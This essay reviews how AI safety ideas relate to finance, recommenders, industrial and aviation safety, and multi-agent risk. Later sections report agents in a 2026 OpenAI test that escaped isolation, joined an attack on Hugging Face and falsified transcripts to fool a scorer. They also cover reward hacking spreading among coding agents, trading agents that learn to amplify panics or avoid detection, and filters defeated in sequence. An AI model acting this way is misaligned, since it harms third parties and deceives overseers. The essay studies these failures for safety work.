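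Cliff and Northrop thought the world had been lucky with the timing. If prices had plunged just before US markets closed, they would have had no time to recover, and traders in Tokyo and then Europe might have responded by selling. They wanted governments to build national simulations of the financial system, on the scale of weather forecasting, to estimate the chances of different disasters rather than to predict prices.

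These reviews could not have taken much from research on AI shutdown, because the main papers on corrigibility and safe interruption came out from 2015 onwards.

### Hall's deep trading agents

The clearest borrowing from AI safety in finance is *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech that Jonathan Hall gave in May 2024. Hall is a former trader and an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system. Hall (2024) considered what might happen if neural networks chose and carried out trading strategies themselves. He called these networks "deep trading agents" and invented two examples, Val and Flo.

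Val estimates what an asset is worth, then buys it when cheap and sells it when expensive. Its developers train it on past prices and economic data, then refine it with human feedback. A person repeatedly chooses between two possible actions, and Val's reward function gradually shifts to match those choices. Developers use this method because they find it hard to write down the reward they want. Hall pointed out that they still don't know exactly what reward the system ends up with.

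If Val outperformed human traders, investors would move their money to Val and similar programs. Prices might become more accurate, but the market would lose the variety that helps it absorb shocks. Hall compared this to the 1990s, when many firms copied the methods of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had Nobel prize-winning founders and almost collapsed in 1998.

Flo predicts what other traders will do. Hall worried that it might learn to collude, as programs had in simulations, or to make a crisis worse. Suppose Flo earns $1 million on a calm day and $50 million on a panic day. If 1% of days are panic days, it averages $1.49 million a day. If selling heavily whenever prices began to fall raised that share to 3%, its average would rise to $2.47 million. Training a program only to maximize profit would reward this behavior, and its managers might see no sign of it on calm days.

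Hall used examples from AI safety to explain the danger of a badly chosen objective. One was the imaginary factory AI that turns the universe into paperclips. Another, in a footnote on reward hacking, was a program that circles endlessly in a computer game to collect bonus points. As a possible remedy, he cited a 2022 Anthropic paper on constitutional training, in which a model evaluates its own output against written principles and learns from the result. Regulators or exchanges could require Flo's constitution to include their rule books. Hall was unsure this was necessary, because managers are already responsible for what their algorithms do, and he expected each firm to need its own solution.

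He made three proposals:

- Firms should train agents extensively, test them in simulated markets alongside other agents, and keep them within closely monitored loss limits.
- They should train agents to follow the regulators' rules, and repeat the training so that agents do not forget them.
- They should use stress tests to search for hidden objectives, such as a tendency to amplify shocks.

Hall also wanted tests of whether an agent valued following the rules or had only learned not to get caught. A risk manager with no knowledge of AI safety could have written most of the first proposal. The other two draw much more on AI safety, and Hall repeatedly called for AI safety experts to work with regulators and firms.

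He called the speech an "extended thought experiment". He said that the risks came from possible future systems and that he saw nothing of the kind in the market at the time. As evidence of firms' caution, he cited a Dutch survey of firms that trade with their own money. It found that they used machine learning widely, but mostly simple methods such as linear and logistic regression.

Hall has also argued that finance is a good place to test alignment because its rules are already written down. In a webinar described in the Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector*, he said that if developers cannot align an agent with clear regulations, they will struggle even more with human morals. He may overestimate how clear the regulations are. Spoofing, for example, depends on whether a trader intended to cancel an order, and intent is hard to establish for a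 neural network.

### From a thought experiment to official concern

In October 2025 Hall told MPs that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for a "wait-and-see approach" that it said exposed the public to potential serious harm (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). Deputy governor Sarah Breeden disputed that description in a letter to the committee. In April, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the Bank's tests would focus on herding, in which many agents make the same trades and deepen a fall in prices.

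In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June, Breeden (2026) warned that herding, where agents respond in the same way to the same event, could make markets more volatile, especially if the agents' objectives drift from their original goals or from public policy. She called this drift a form of misalignment and cited research by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models. She also cited METR, an independent evaluator, on how quickly AI is improving. These citations are direct evidence that AI safety research had reached the Bank.

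Breeden wanted to explore whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. She also asked whether markets need guardrails that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Existing rules were not written for autonomous agents, and she thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to supervise everything they do.

The herding tests include a simulation that the Bank is building with the BIS and Germany's central bank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) puts language models in charge of investment portfolios in an artificial market. It compares their decisions with those of programs that follow fixed rules, and looks for conditions that make the models act more or less alike. This is a small step towards the simulations that Cliff and Northrop wanted, though their review may not have influenced it.

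Herding may depend on the type of AI that firms choose. The European Central Bank has run simulations with language models and with agents trained by reinforcement learning. The language models behaved less predictably but were less coordinated, according to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance*. If real markets work the same way, replacing reinforcement learning agents with language models could reduce the risk of herding but make individual agents harder to supervise.

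The warnings grew more frequent in the autumn. In September Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In November Hall returned to the themes of his 2024 speech, warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

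Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had illustrated "the challenges in aligning and controlling" agents, individually and in groups. Alignment had moved in two and a half years from one committee member's personal thought experiment to the summary of the Bank's main publication on financial risk, probably because agents had begun to misbehave in public. Breeden said the Bank had been surprised by how fast AI advanced in the spring.

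*Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Bank's committee still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions to be limited. The committee also warned that agents could destabilize markets even if each one pursued its intended objective. This warning is closer to the work of Perrow and the systems engineers than to alignment research, because making each agent more obedient would not stop them all from selling at once.

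The Dutch market regulator, AFM, may also have drawn on AI safety ideas. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) says firms should prevent models from "exploiting loopholes in the model's objectives or constraints", which is a good description of reward hacking. It also describes a possible future in which trading models learn which behaviour triggers regulators' alerts and avoid it. That resembles Hall's fear of agents that learn not to get caught, but the resemblance alone does not show where the AFM got the idea.

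### What trading firms say they use

Trading firms describe their safeguards in much older terms. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for the wholesale markets, based its *AI in Trading* (2026) on discussions with practitioners at its member firms. These firms mostly use AI in small parts of larger systems, for example to forecast prices or to choose an exchange for an order.

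One of its illustrative cases is a currency dealer that uses a language model to read news reports and central bank documents. The model only produces a signal, which other models combine with market data to predict prices and risks. A program trained by reinforcement learning then adjusts the dealer's prices and recommends trades. Before any order leaves the firm, separate controls check its price and size and the firm's total position. These controls contain no AI and work the same way whatever the models recommend.

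This is the protection layer familiar from process plants and from Rule 15c3-5, which the FMSB lists in its bibliography. All eight entries there are laws, regulatory guidance or industry standards, and none is AI safety research. The bibliography shows which authorities the FMSB considered relevant, though practitioners may have read other work.

The same publication gives an example of reward hacking without using the term. An agent trained to get the best possible trades might learn to influence other traders by placing large orders and quickly cancelling them, which is spoofing, without anyone intending it. Hall's approach would be to train the agent to respect the rule against spoofing, whereas the FMSB recommends independent controls that detect the pattern. The two could work together. The FMSB's approach has the advantage that it doesn't require anyone to know what the agent has learned,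 but it can catch only patterns that someone thought to look for.

The FMSB argues, less convincingly, that the risk of collusion between AI agents is in principle the same as between two human traders. But in simulations, programs have colluded without an agreement, which competition law is poorly suited to address. The FMSB also sees no clear need for separate AI regulation, a conclusion that is in its members' interest.

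Its account matters to policy because Breeden cited it as evidence that firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank therefore relies partly on the industry's description of itself. It also has its own data from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the FCA. Business Quarter gives the shares of respondents using agents with different amounts of authority:

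| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The survey covers financial services in general, so an agent that acts within restrictions might be handling customers' complaints rather than trading shares. Still, nearly half of the firms let some agents act, which makes the old question of how to limit them more pressing.

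Reports about individual firms are harder to compare because people use "autonomous" in different ways. The FMSB found no fully autonomous AI in wholesale trading, yet Euromoney's *Foreign exchange* refers to "fully autonomous trading algos" at the Dutch bank ING. Both descriptions may be accurate, because an execution algorithm can work without approval for each order while a person monitors it. The CFA Institute reports that the investment firm Man Group has a system called AlphaGPT that generates trading ideas, writes the code and tests it on past data. AI therefore has a large role in this research but does not necessarily place orders.

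Practitioners disagree more about when AI will trade autonomously than about whether it will. The TRADE's *The buy-side on AI* reports that the general view at an industry workshop with 50 experts was that firms were not quite ready for fully autonomous AI to execute trades, but that it was "only a matter of time". *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders interviewed more recently expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. Their concern overlaps with AI safety, but it could have come from the news or from Knight Capital's losses.

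### Recommender researchers and alignment

AI safety has had closer contact with recommender systems, because some people worked on both. In 2019 Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon published *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. They argued that making recommenders serve users' values was one of the best causes to work on, especially for people with skills in computing or product design. Their main reason was that the work might also help align much more powerful AI in the future.

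Readers raised doubts in the comments, and Vendrov and Nixon conceded that some of their evidence was weak. Later research has not settled the question in their favour, since most experiments on live feeds have found small effects or none. Their main argument depends only partly on how much harm recommenders do now, and also on whether methods developed for ranking videos would work on a system that can plan and act in the world, which nobody had shown.

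Vendrov and Nixon then joined Jonathan Stray, Steven Adler and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had worked on the off-switch game, to write *What Are You Optimizing For? Aligning Recommender Systems with Human Values*. They studied cases of companies changing their recommenders to serve values such as accuracy, diversity and well-being. Most of these companies had used what the paper calls "values engineering", adding predicted quality labels, like YouTube's, to the ranking formula. If the penalty for clickbait is 10 points, an article with a predicted 80% chance of being clickbait loses 8.

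Companies were already doing values engineering before alignment researchers named it, so it is better evidence of independent discovery than of borrowing. Stray and his co-authors thought that it had worked for a variety of problems, but that companies dealt with them one at a time and seldom involved users. They looked to alignment research for more direct ways to learn people's values, such as systems that ask users questions as they go, or panels of people who study an issue before judging it.

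Platforms have adopted some of the methods favoured in the paper. Facebook and YouTube both use surveys to rank videos, but YouTube was surveying viewers before the paper appeared. Deliberating panels have had much less influence on everyday ranking.

Platform researchers have encountered alignment ideas. Staff from Google, Meta and Spotify co-wrote *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) with Stray, Hadfield-Menell and others. Stray, who works at a Berkeley research centre founded by Stuart Russell, also helped write up the workshop where staff from seven platforms compared their experience of ranking. There is no public evidence that a company changed a live ranking formula because of alignment research. Companies rarely explain such decisions, so this absence is weak evidence either way.

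Recommender researchers also found the problem of proxy metrics on their own, about ten years before AI researchers popularized the term "reward hacking". In *Being Accurate Is Not Enough* (2006), Sean McNee, John Riedl and Joseph Konstan criticized their field for judging systems mainly by how accurately they predicted people's ratings. They imagined a travel recommender that suggests only places the user has already visited, which could score very well on the usual tests and still be useless.

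The criticism did not solve the problem. In *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy* (2020), Dietmar Jannach and Christine Bauer argued that academic researchers still concentrated on accuracy in tests on old data and paid too little attention to whether recommendations helped anyone. The fallacy, named after the US defence secretary Robert McNamara, is to rely on what is easy to measure and ignore the rest. Researchers had known about the problem for 14 years by then, so a lack of contact with AI safety cannot be the main reason it persisted. Accuracy on old data is easy to measure, and journals and conferences accept papers that rely on it.

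AI safety research contributed more to the idea that a recommender might plan ahead to change its users. Researchers with ties to the field wrote several of the main simulations. Platforms do not appear to have published tests for this behaviour in their own systems.

### Guidance for plants and aircraft

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Under its four principles, operators should understand AI's particular risks, consider whether a plant needs it, establish governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. The agencies advise against using language models to make safety decisions. They also warn that staff who depend on AI may lose their manual skills, a concern similar to one Bainbridge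 raised about automation in 1983.

This advice comes from cybersecurity and functional safety, the engineering of systems such as the steam-valve shutdown described earlier. An engineer could follow it without reading any alignment research. It mainly covers AI as a component that may be wrong, drift over time or let attackers in, with little on systems that might exploit their objectives or resist correction. This is a reasonable priority for current plants, because a separate shutdown system limits the damage from a controller failure, whatever its cause.

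EASA's guidance on machine learning in aviation builds on existing methods for flight software. Like AI safety, it is concerned with reliable behaviour, but people in aviation had their own reasons to care about reliability long before neural networks.

In both fields, the case that AI safety ideas did not reach practitioners rests mostly on a lack of evidence that they did. No survey, interview study or citation analysis appears to show how many control engineers have read AI safety research or used it in a design. Official guidance is a poor substitute, because committees tend to cite standards and laws even when their members have read more widely. Interviewing the engineers who write the standards would be a better test, since they could explain which ideas they considered and why they left some out.

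## What AI safety researchers borrowed and what they overlooked

Borrowing in the other direction is easier to trace because AI safety researchers publish papers and cite their sources. Since 2014 they have taken examples and methods from trading, aviation, nuclear power and process plants. Critics from system safety say they adopted the methods but overlooked the main lesson, that safety depends on the whole system, including its people and organizations, rather than on any one component.

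### From the Flash Crash to a list of tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book that brought AI risk to a wide audience, the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew three lessons from the Flash Crash. The first is that simple programs can have complicated effects when they interact. The second is that a program keeps following its instructions after the assumption behind them has failed, as the mutual fund's algorithm did when it treated heavy trading as a sign of plentiful buyers. The third is that safeguards for fast machines have to work automatically, like the five-second pause in futures trading, because people react too slowly.

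*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, gave the field much of its research programme. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, cover up a mess instead of cleaning it, or push a wet mop into an electrical socket while experimenting. It might also behave badly in a factory after training in an office, or need more feedback than people have time to give.

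"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" borrowed some of its material from older fields. One example is an advertising program that shows popular ads in larger type, which makes them more popular still. For safe experiments, the paper suggests keeping a small drone high enough that a person or another program could rescue it, which is close to the Simplex design. But the paper concentrates on one system and its designers. It mentions engineers of aircraft and other physical systems only briefly, partly because their proofs were often infeasible for modern machine learning.

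Later works borrowed more systematically. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) reviewed techniques from other safety-critical industries, including STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method. Dan Hendrycks's 2024 textbook on AI safety devoted a chapter to safety engineering, covering fault trees, Perrow's normal accidents, high-reliability organizations and Leveson's work.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), to which 96 experts contributed, has a section on lessons from other fields and a long table of methods, including incident reporting, safety cases, the oil industry's bow-tie diagrams and "defence in depth" (several independent layers of protection). It also describes how some nuclear regulators make reactor operators calculate the risk of certain events and keep it below a set threshold. This was not yet typical for general-purpose AI because its risks are hard to quantify.

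A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI companies' safety frameworks still typically had no explicit numerical risk thresholds, unlike those in aviation or nuclear power. The contrast with aviation is weaker than this suggests, because DO-178C doesn't assign a failure rate to flight software either. A bigger difference may be that DO-178C's levels depend on the harm an error could cause in a particular aircraft, whereas AI companies' tiers mostly depend on what a model can do, wherever people use it.

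Trading has supplied fewer formal tools, but its lessons fit AI agents well. Knight Capital checked the orders entering its router but not those leaving it, so a company that runs agents should check their actions as well as their instructions. It should also limit what its agents can do in total, not just individually. If 500 agents may each spend $200 without approval, a shared fault could cost $100,000 while every agent stays within its limit. A $5,000 cap on their combined spending would limit the loss to that amount.

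### Safety cases for frontier models

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues, and separately Marie Buhl and colleagues, proposed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Both groups justified the idea by pointing to industries that already used it, as Feakins and colleagues note. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic the same year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks.

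In one common type of safety argument, called an inability argument, the developer claims that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. For cyberattacks, the developer lists ways an attacker might use the model, chooses tasks that each attack would require, and shows that the model fails them even when testers help it perform as well as it can.

The limit on testing applies here too. Suppose each attempt by a model to break into a computer has an independent 1% chance of success. The model would fail 50 attempts in a row about 60% of the time, so it could easily pass a safety test of that size. An attacker who ran it 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

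The argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm also stops working as models become more capable. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) noted that safety cases would be easier to make for models with limited capabilities. A developer can no longer claim this inability for models like the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and has to show that other safeguards would hold.

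Adoption of safety cases was still limited in November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and experts disagreed about whether such cases suit general-purpose AI. Even leading firms often had no system for connecting real incidents to their safety documents. Plant operators and airlines would consider that a serious gap, because an incident may show that an assumption in the safety case is false.

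Feakins and colleagues come from safety engineering and object to how AI researchers use safety cases. When engineers call an aircraft engine safe, they can point to design decisions that reduced the danger as well as to the tests it passed. Most safety cases for frontier AI start from the finished model and rely on testers having found nothing unacceptable. Feakins and colleagues want them to cover earlier decisions too, such as whether to remove dangerous biological information from the training data, or whether to build a model whose reasoning people cannot read.

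They also found errors in how AI safety researchers had borrowed the safety case. One published template cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but includes no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing a safety case alongside a "risk case" written by critics, and the interim international report repeated the suggestion. But the inventors of risk cases had meant them to replace safety cases, and British defence authorities had already considered and rejected them.

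The criticism about timing is more serious, but AI developers would find it hard to address. An engine designer knows why a thicker blade is less likely to break, whereas an AI developer often cannot predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. Starting a safety case earlier might therefore produce more documents without giving much more confidence. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has argued that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence because writing a safety case can distort their thinking. Feakins and colleagues reply that his objection applies to "paper safety", which their own field has criticized for years.

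### The system-safety critique

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI.

| Leveson's lesson | What Dobbe recommends for AI |
|---|---|
| Reliable components do not guarantee safety | Look for hazards in the whole system, including how people use it |
| A chain of events cannot fully explain an accident | Set limits on people and organizations as well as software |
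| Risk calculations are not always the best way to understand safety | Write down the conditions under which the system is safe |
| Operators' errors come from their working environment | Keep designers' and operators' understanding of the system in line |
| Reliable software can be unsafe | Include software suppliers and cloud services in the hazard analysis |
| Systems drift towards higher risk | Use audits, investigations and reporting systems to detect the drift |
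| Blame gets in the way of safety | Build a culture in which people can report problems |

Dobbe applies the third lesson using four conditions from control engineering. A controller needs a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe the results and a model of the process it controls. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities who used a risk-scoring system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The system relied on illegitimate data about people, did not account for what an accusation would do to a family, and had no safeguard against false accusations. A more accurate score would have corrected only some of these faults.

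*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024; dated to 2020 by Dobbe) compares the 2016 research programme with real failures. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber had a way to review its drivers' behaviour, but managers rarely used it. An AI researcher might overlook this, classify the crash as a problem of absent supervision, and design a system that copes without a supervisor.

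Raji and Dobbe overstate their case when they say that US investigators named Uber's poor safety culture as the official cause of the crash. Dobbe's later chapter reports that the investigators gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing factors. The crash still supports their point that a safeguard can work technically and fail because an organization neglects it.

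The criticism sharpened after the international report. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) objects that the report defines safety as avoiding harmful outputs, which is closer to reliability. A very accurate facial recognition system can help a government persecute people, while an unreliable weather forecast need not endanger an aircraft, because pilots receive updated measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe welcomes the report's passage on system safety but notes that the executive summary omits it.

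In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems are "not so novel nor resistant to assessment". One of their examples is a health-care model that used past spending as a proxy for how ill patients were. Black patients in the United States had received less care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias, but the proxy metric hid it from them.

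Kroll and colleagues name Bostrom and Hendrycks among writers who wrongly treat AI as so new that safety has to start from scratch. This is unfair to both, since Bostrom uses the Flash Crash as an example and Hendrycks has a chapter on safety engineering. The criticism fits *Concrete Problems* better, but it has become less true of the field over time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn auditors against judging a company's safety from one component alone, and want them to examine its computers, governance and internal use of AI as well as its models. This is in substance a system safety approach, and many of the paper's authors work in AI safety.

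### How far AI differs from older machines

Dobbe concedes that it would be naive to think system-safety methods can be "straightforwardly applied" to AI. One difficulty is that a valve manufacturer can count how often its valves stick, but a new AI model has no failure history, and its predecessor's may not apply. This is a strong objection to calculating accident probabilities, which Leveson distrusts anyway, but it matters much less for STPA, which starts from possible harms and needs no failure rates.

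General-purpose models also have no fixed specification. Analysts can list every situation in which a train-door controller should open the doors, but they can't do this for a model that may write a poem, advise a patient or operate a computer. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that many safety-critical jobs need simpler systems. This position is consistent, but it doesn't help people manage the general-purpose systems already in use. Those people could analyse one use at a time. For example, a hospital can specify what a model must never do with prescriptions, even if the developer can't write rules for every customer.

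The hardest problem is that a capable model may work against its safeguards, whereas a stuck valve does not alter the sensor that would reveal it. Security engineers have long dealt with intelligent attackers, but they can try to keep those attackers out. An AI agent needs access to do its job. STPA can still help by identifying which records and controls an agent must not be able to change, but its users would have to treat the agent as a possible opponent, which ordinary hazard analysis seldom does with a controller.

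*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes a position between the two camps, arguing that frontier AI brings new kinds of problems but that its emerging safety practices often conflict with established risk management and may undermine it. Whether AI safety researchers overlooked something important therefore depends on the problem. Four problems that older fields know well are a fair test: safeguards that share a weakness, machines with no safe state, overloaded human monitors and failures among interacting machines.

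### Safeguards that share a weakness

AI companies often train a model to refuse harmful requests and add separate filters for what users send and what the model produces. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, the international report illustrates such layers with a "Swiss cheese diagram". Each layer is a slice with holes, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. Kroll and colleagues object that this picture assumes failures are random.

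Suppose each of the three layers misses 10% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, 1 harmful request in 1,000 gets through. But if 2% of harmful requests use a disguise that all three miss, at least 20 in 1,000 get through, even though each layer still misses only 10%. Attackers choose their requests, so one who discovers the disguise can use it every time.

AI safety researchers have only recently measured how layered safeguards fail. In 2025 Ian McKenzie and colleagues built a set of filters that stopped every attack in a conventional test on catastrophic requests. They then got past the filters 71% of the time by defeating them one after another. The same year, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which makes it riskier for companies to use one model to check another.

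This work is good, but it came about nine years after *Concrete Problems*, and nuclear and process engineers had been estimating common-cause failures for decades. It also has not yet given developers an accepted equivalent of *β*, the fraction of failures with a shared cause, for comparing two sets of safeguards.

### Stopping an agent that has no safe state

Research on shutdown has usually assumed that being off is harmless. *Concrete Problems* came close to raising the question of what a safe state would be. It suggested measuring a robot's side effects by comparing the robot's plan with what would happen if it stood still. This works for a cleaning robot in an office, but a car that stands still on a motorway may cause a crash.

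Software agents have the same problem, though it is less visible. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new system, and someone stops it after 6,000. Some customers may appear in both systems, and others only in the old one. As at Knight Capital, the stop prevents further damage, but people have to work out what state the system was left in before they can repair it.

Database engineers have a partial solution, the transaction, which either completes a whole group of changes or undoes them all, but it cannot take back an email or a payment. Developers could let agents act freely where the software can undo their work and require approval where it cannot. An agent that people still trust could also finish its current step before stopping, like a factory machine that brakes before the power goes off.

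AI safety research has done little on AI agents' lack of a safe state compared with its work on whether machines resist shutdown. The critics have a good case, because this problem already exists and does not depend on any future capability.

### The burden on human monitors

*Concrete Problems* recognized in 2016 that people could not check everything an AI system did. It called this problem scalable oversight and looked for ways to train a system with only occasional human feedback. This approach treats human attention as scarce, but Bainbridge argued that attention and skill also fade when people watch a reliable machine.

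Raji and Dobbe illustrate the difference with a Tesla that drove into a lorry in Florida in 2016 while its Autopilot was on, killing the driver. The car was interruptible in the technical sense, since the driver could have braked at any moment. But the driver relied too much on the automation, and US investigators found that the car's monitoring of the steering wheel was not an effective way to check the driver's engagement. A proof that a machine will obey an interruption therefore offers little protection if nobody is ready to interrupt it.

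Under Leveson's design principles, which Dobbe recommends for AI, operators should have more than one way to restore safety, be able to act in small steps, and see their own mistakes while they can still correct them. An agent that asks for approval of a 40-step plan violates the second principle, because the operator has to accept or reject the whole plan at once.

An investigation in the summer of 2026 showed how quickly agents can produce more text than people can read. Three outside researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, where they were given more than 70,000 messages and files written by its agents and about 1,300 very long transcripts. If all three had read for ten hours a day, they would have had about eight minutes for each transcript and no time for the messages. They had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents", according to METR's *Brief independent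 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

METR used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's services, so at least some of this analysis probably ran on models from the company under investigation. If those models fail to notice the same things as the agents they examined, the investigators could miss them too. AI safety researchers saw early that people would need help from machines, but they have given less attention to how people stay alert and competent while relying on that help.

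### Failures among many agents

Bostrom's lesson about interacting programs had little influence on *Concrete Problems*, which came out two years later. Research on cooperation among AI systems grew from about 2020. In early 2025, Lewis Hammond and colleagues published the fullest treatment of the dangers, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They distinguished agents that fail to coordinate, come into conflict, or collude against people's interests, and they drew on examples from financial markets. The field therefore had a good description of the problem, but the events of July 2026 suggest that it had not yet changed how companies tested their models.

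OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to isolate from one another. Mistakes in the test made some of their tasks impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, agents found traces of one another in a service they all used to install software. About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages through it, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

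The agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. One agent coordinated much of the work, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received tasks that traced back to it. Some agents took part in experiments that risked their own scores to gain information for the group. Others looked for ways to falsify the transcripts of their actions because they wrongly expected the scoring program to read those transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale.

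Both sides of the argument can use this incident. The accident happened because a system that needed isolation relied on an installation service that its makers had not designed to keep users apart. The service itself had not failed, and STPA is designed to find this kind of hazard. The accident was also a common-cause failure, because one shared service defeated the isolation of more than a thousand agents. But the falsified transcripts support the reply that AI differs from older machines, because refinery pumps do not falsify their maintenance logs to get a better score.

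Stopping individual agents would not have been enough either. New agents joined when OpenAI launched further batches, and at least one received a summary of earlier work from the agent that had started the message board. To reach a safe state, the company would have had to end the agents' runs and also clear what they had left for one another.

One of the investigators titled an essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. An expert's surprise is modest evidence that the field had not taken its own warnings seriously enough. Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

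The investigation borrowed only partly from aviation. US air accident investigators do not need an airline's permission, whereas METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation. METR did not examine the company's planned remedies and let it remove confidential information, though METR says no unmarked removal affected its conclusions. It also admits that it considered whether its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR now wants outsiders to trace such behaviour to its root causes, including particular training runs. Dobbe would call this too narrow, because a search for root causes tends to stop at a technical fault. Investigators should also ask why a company launched thousands of agents on a test with impossible tasks.

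A controlled study supports the concern about groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. In the main experiments, 7% of agents working alone cheated this way anyway. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

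Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, which would be an excellent result for a protection layer. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated too. The reviewer's error rate is therefore a poor measure of the group's safety. Warnings from honest agents worked better, as long as the system had not accepted the cheat. In groups with one cheat and no warning, 61 of 80 agents copied it. One warning cut this to 12, and two cut it to 2. After the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents copied it despite a warning.

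Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the figures do not measure how often this happens in practice. The spread also depended on the task. In networks of 256 agents, cheating passed between neighbours on one problem, but on the next all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, another study found that an earlier Claude model was more prone to copying cheats than an OpenAI model.

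The results are still a strong argument against approving a model based on tests in which it works alone. They also suggest that a company could add an inexpensive safeguard by keeping rejected work out of the record that other agents read, and by having its system flag a faulty test instead of rewarding any agent that gets past it.
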